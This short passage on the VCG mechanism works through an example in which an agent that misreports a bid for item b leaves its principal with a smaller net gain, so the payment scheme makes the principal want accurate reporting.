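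VCG can't ensure that the agent's values match those of the person it represents. If principal 1 tells an agent to drive a hard bargain and the agent reports 0 for b, principal 1 gets a, pays 0.8 and nets 0.2 instead of 0.3. The payments therefore give principal 1 a reason to want an accurate agent.
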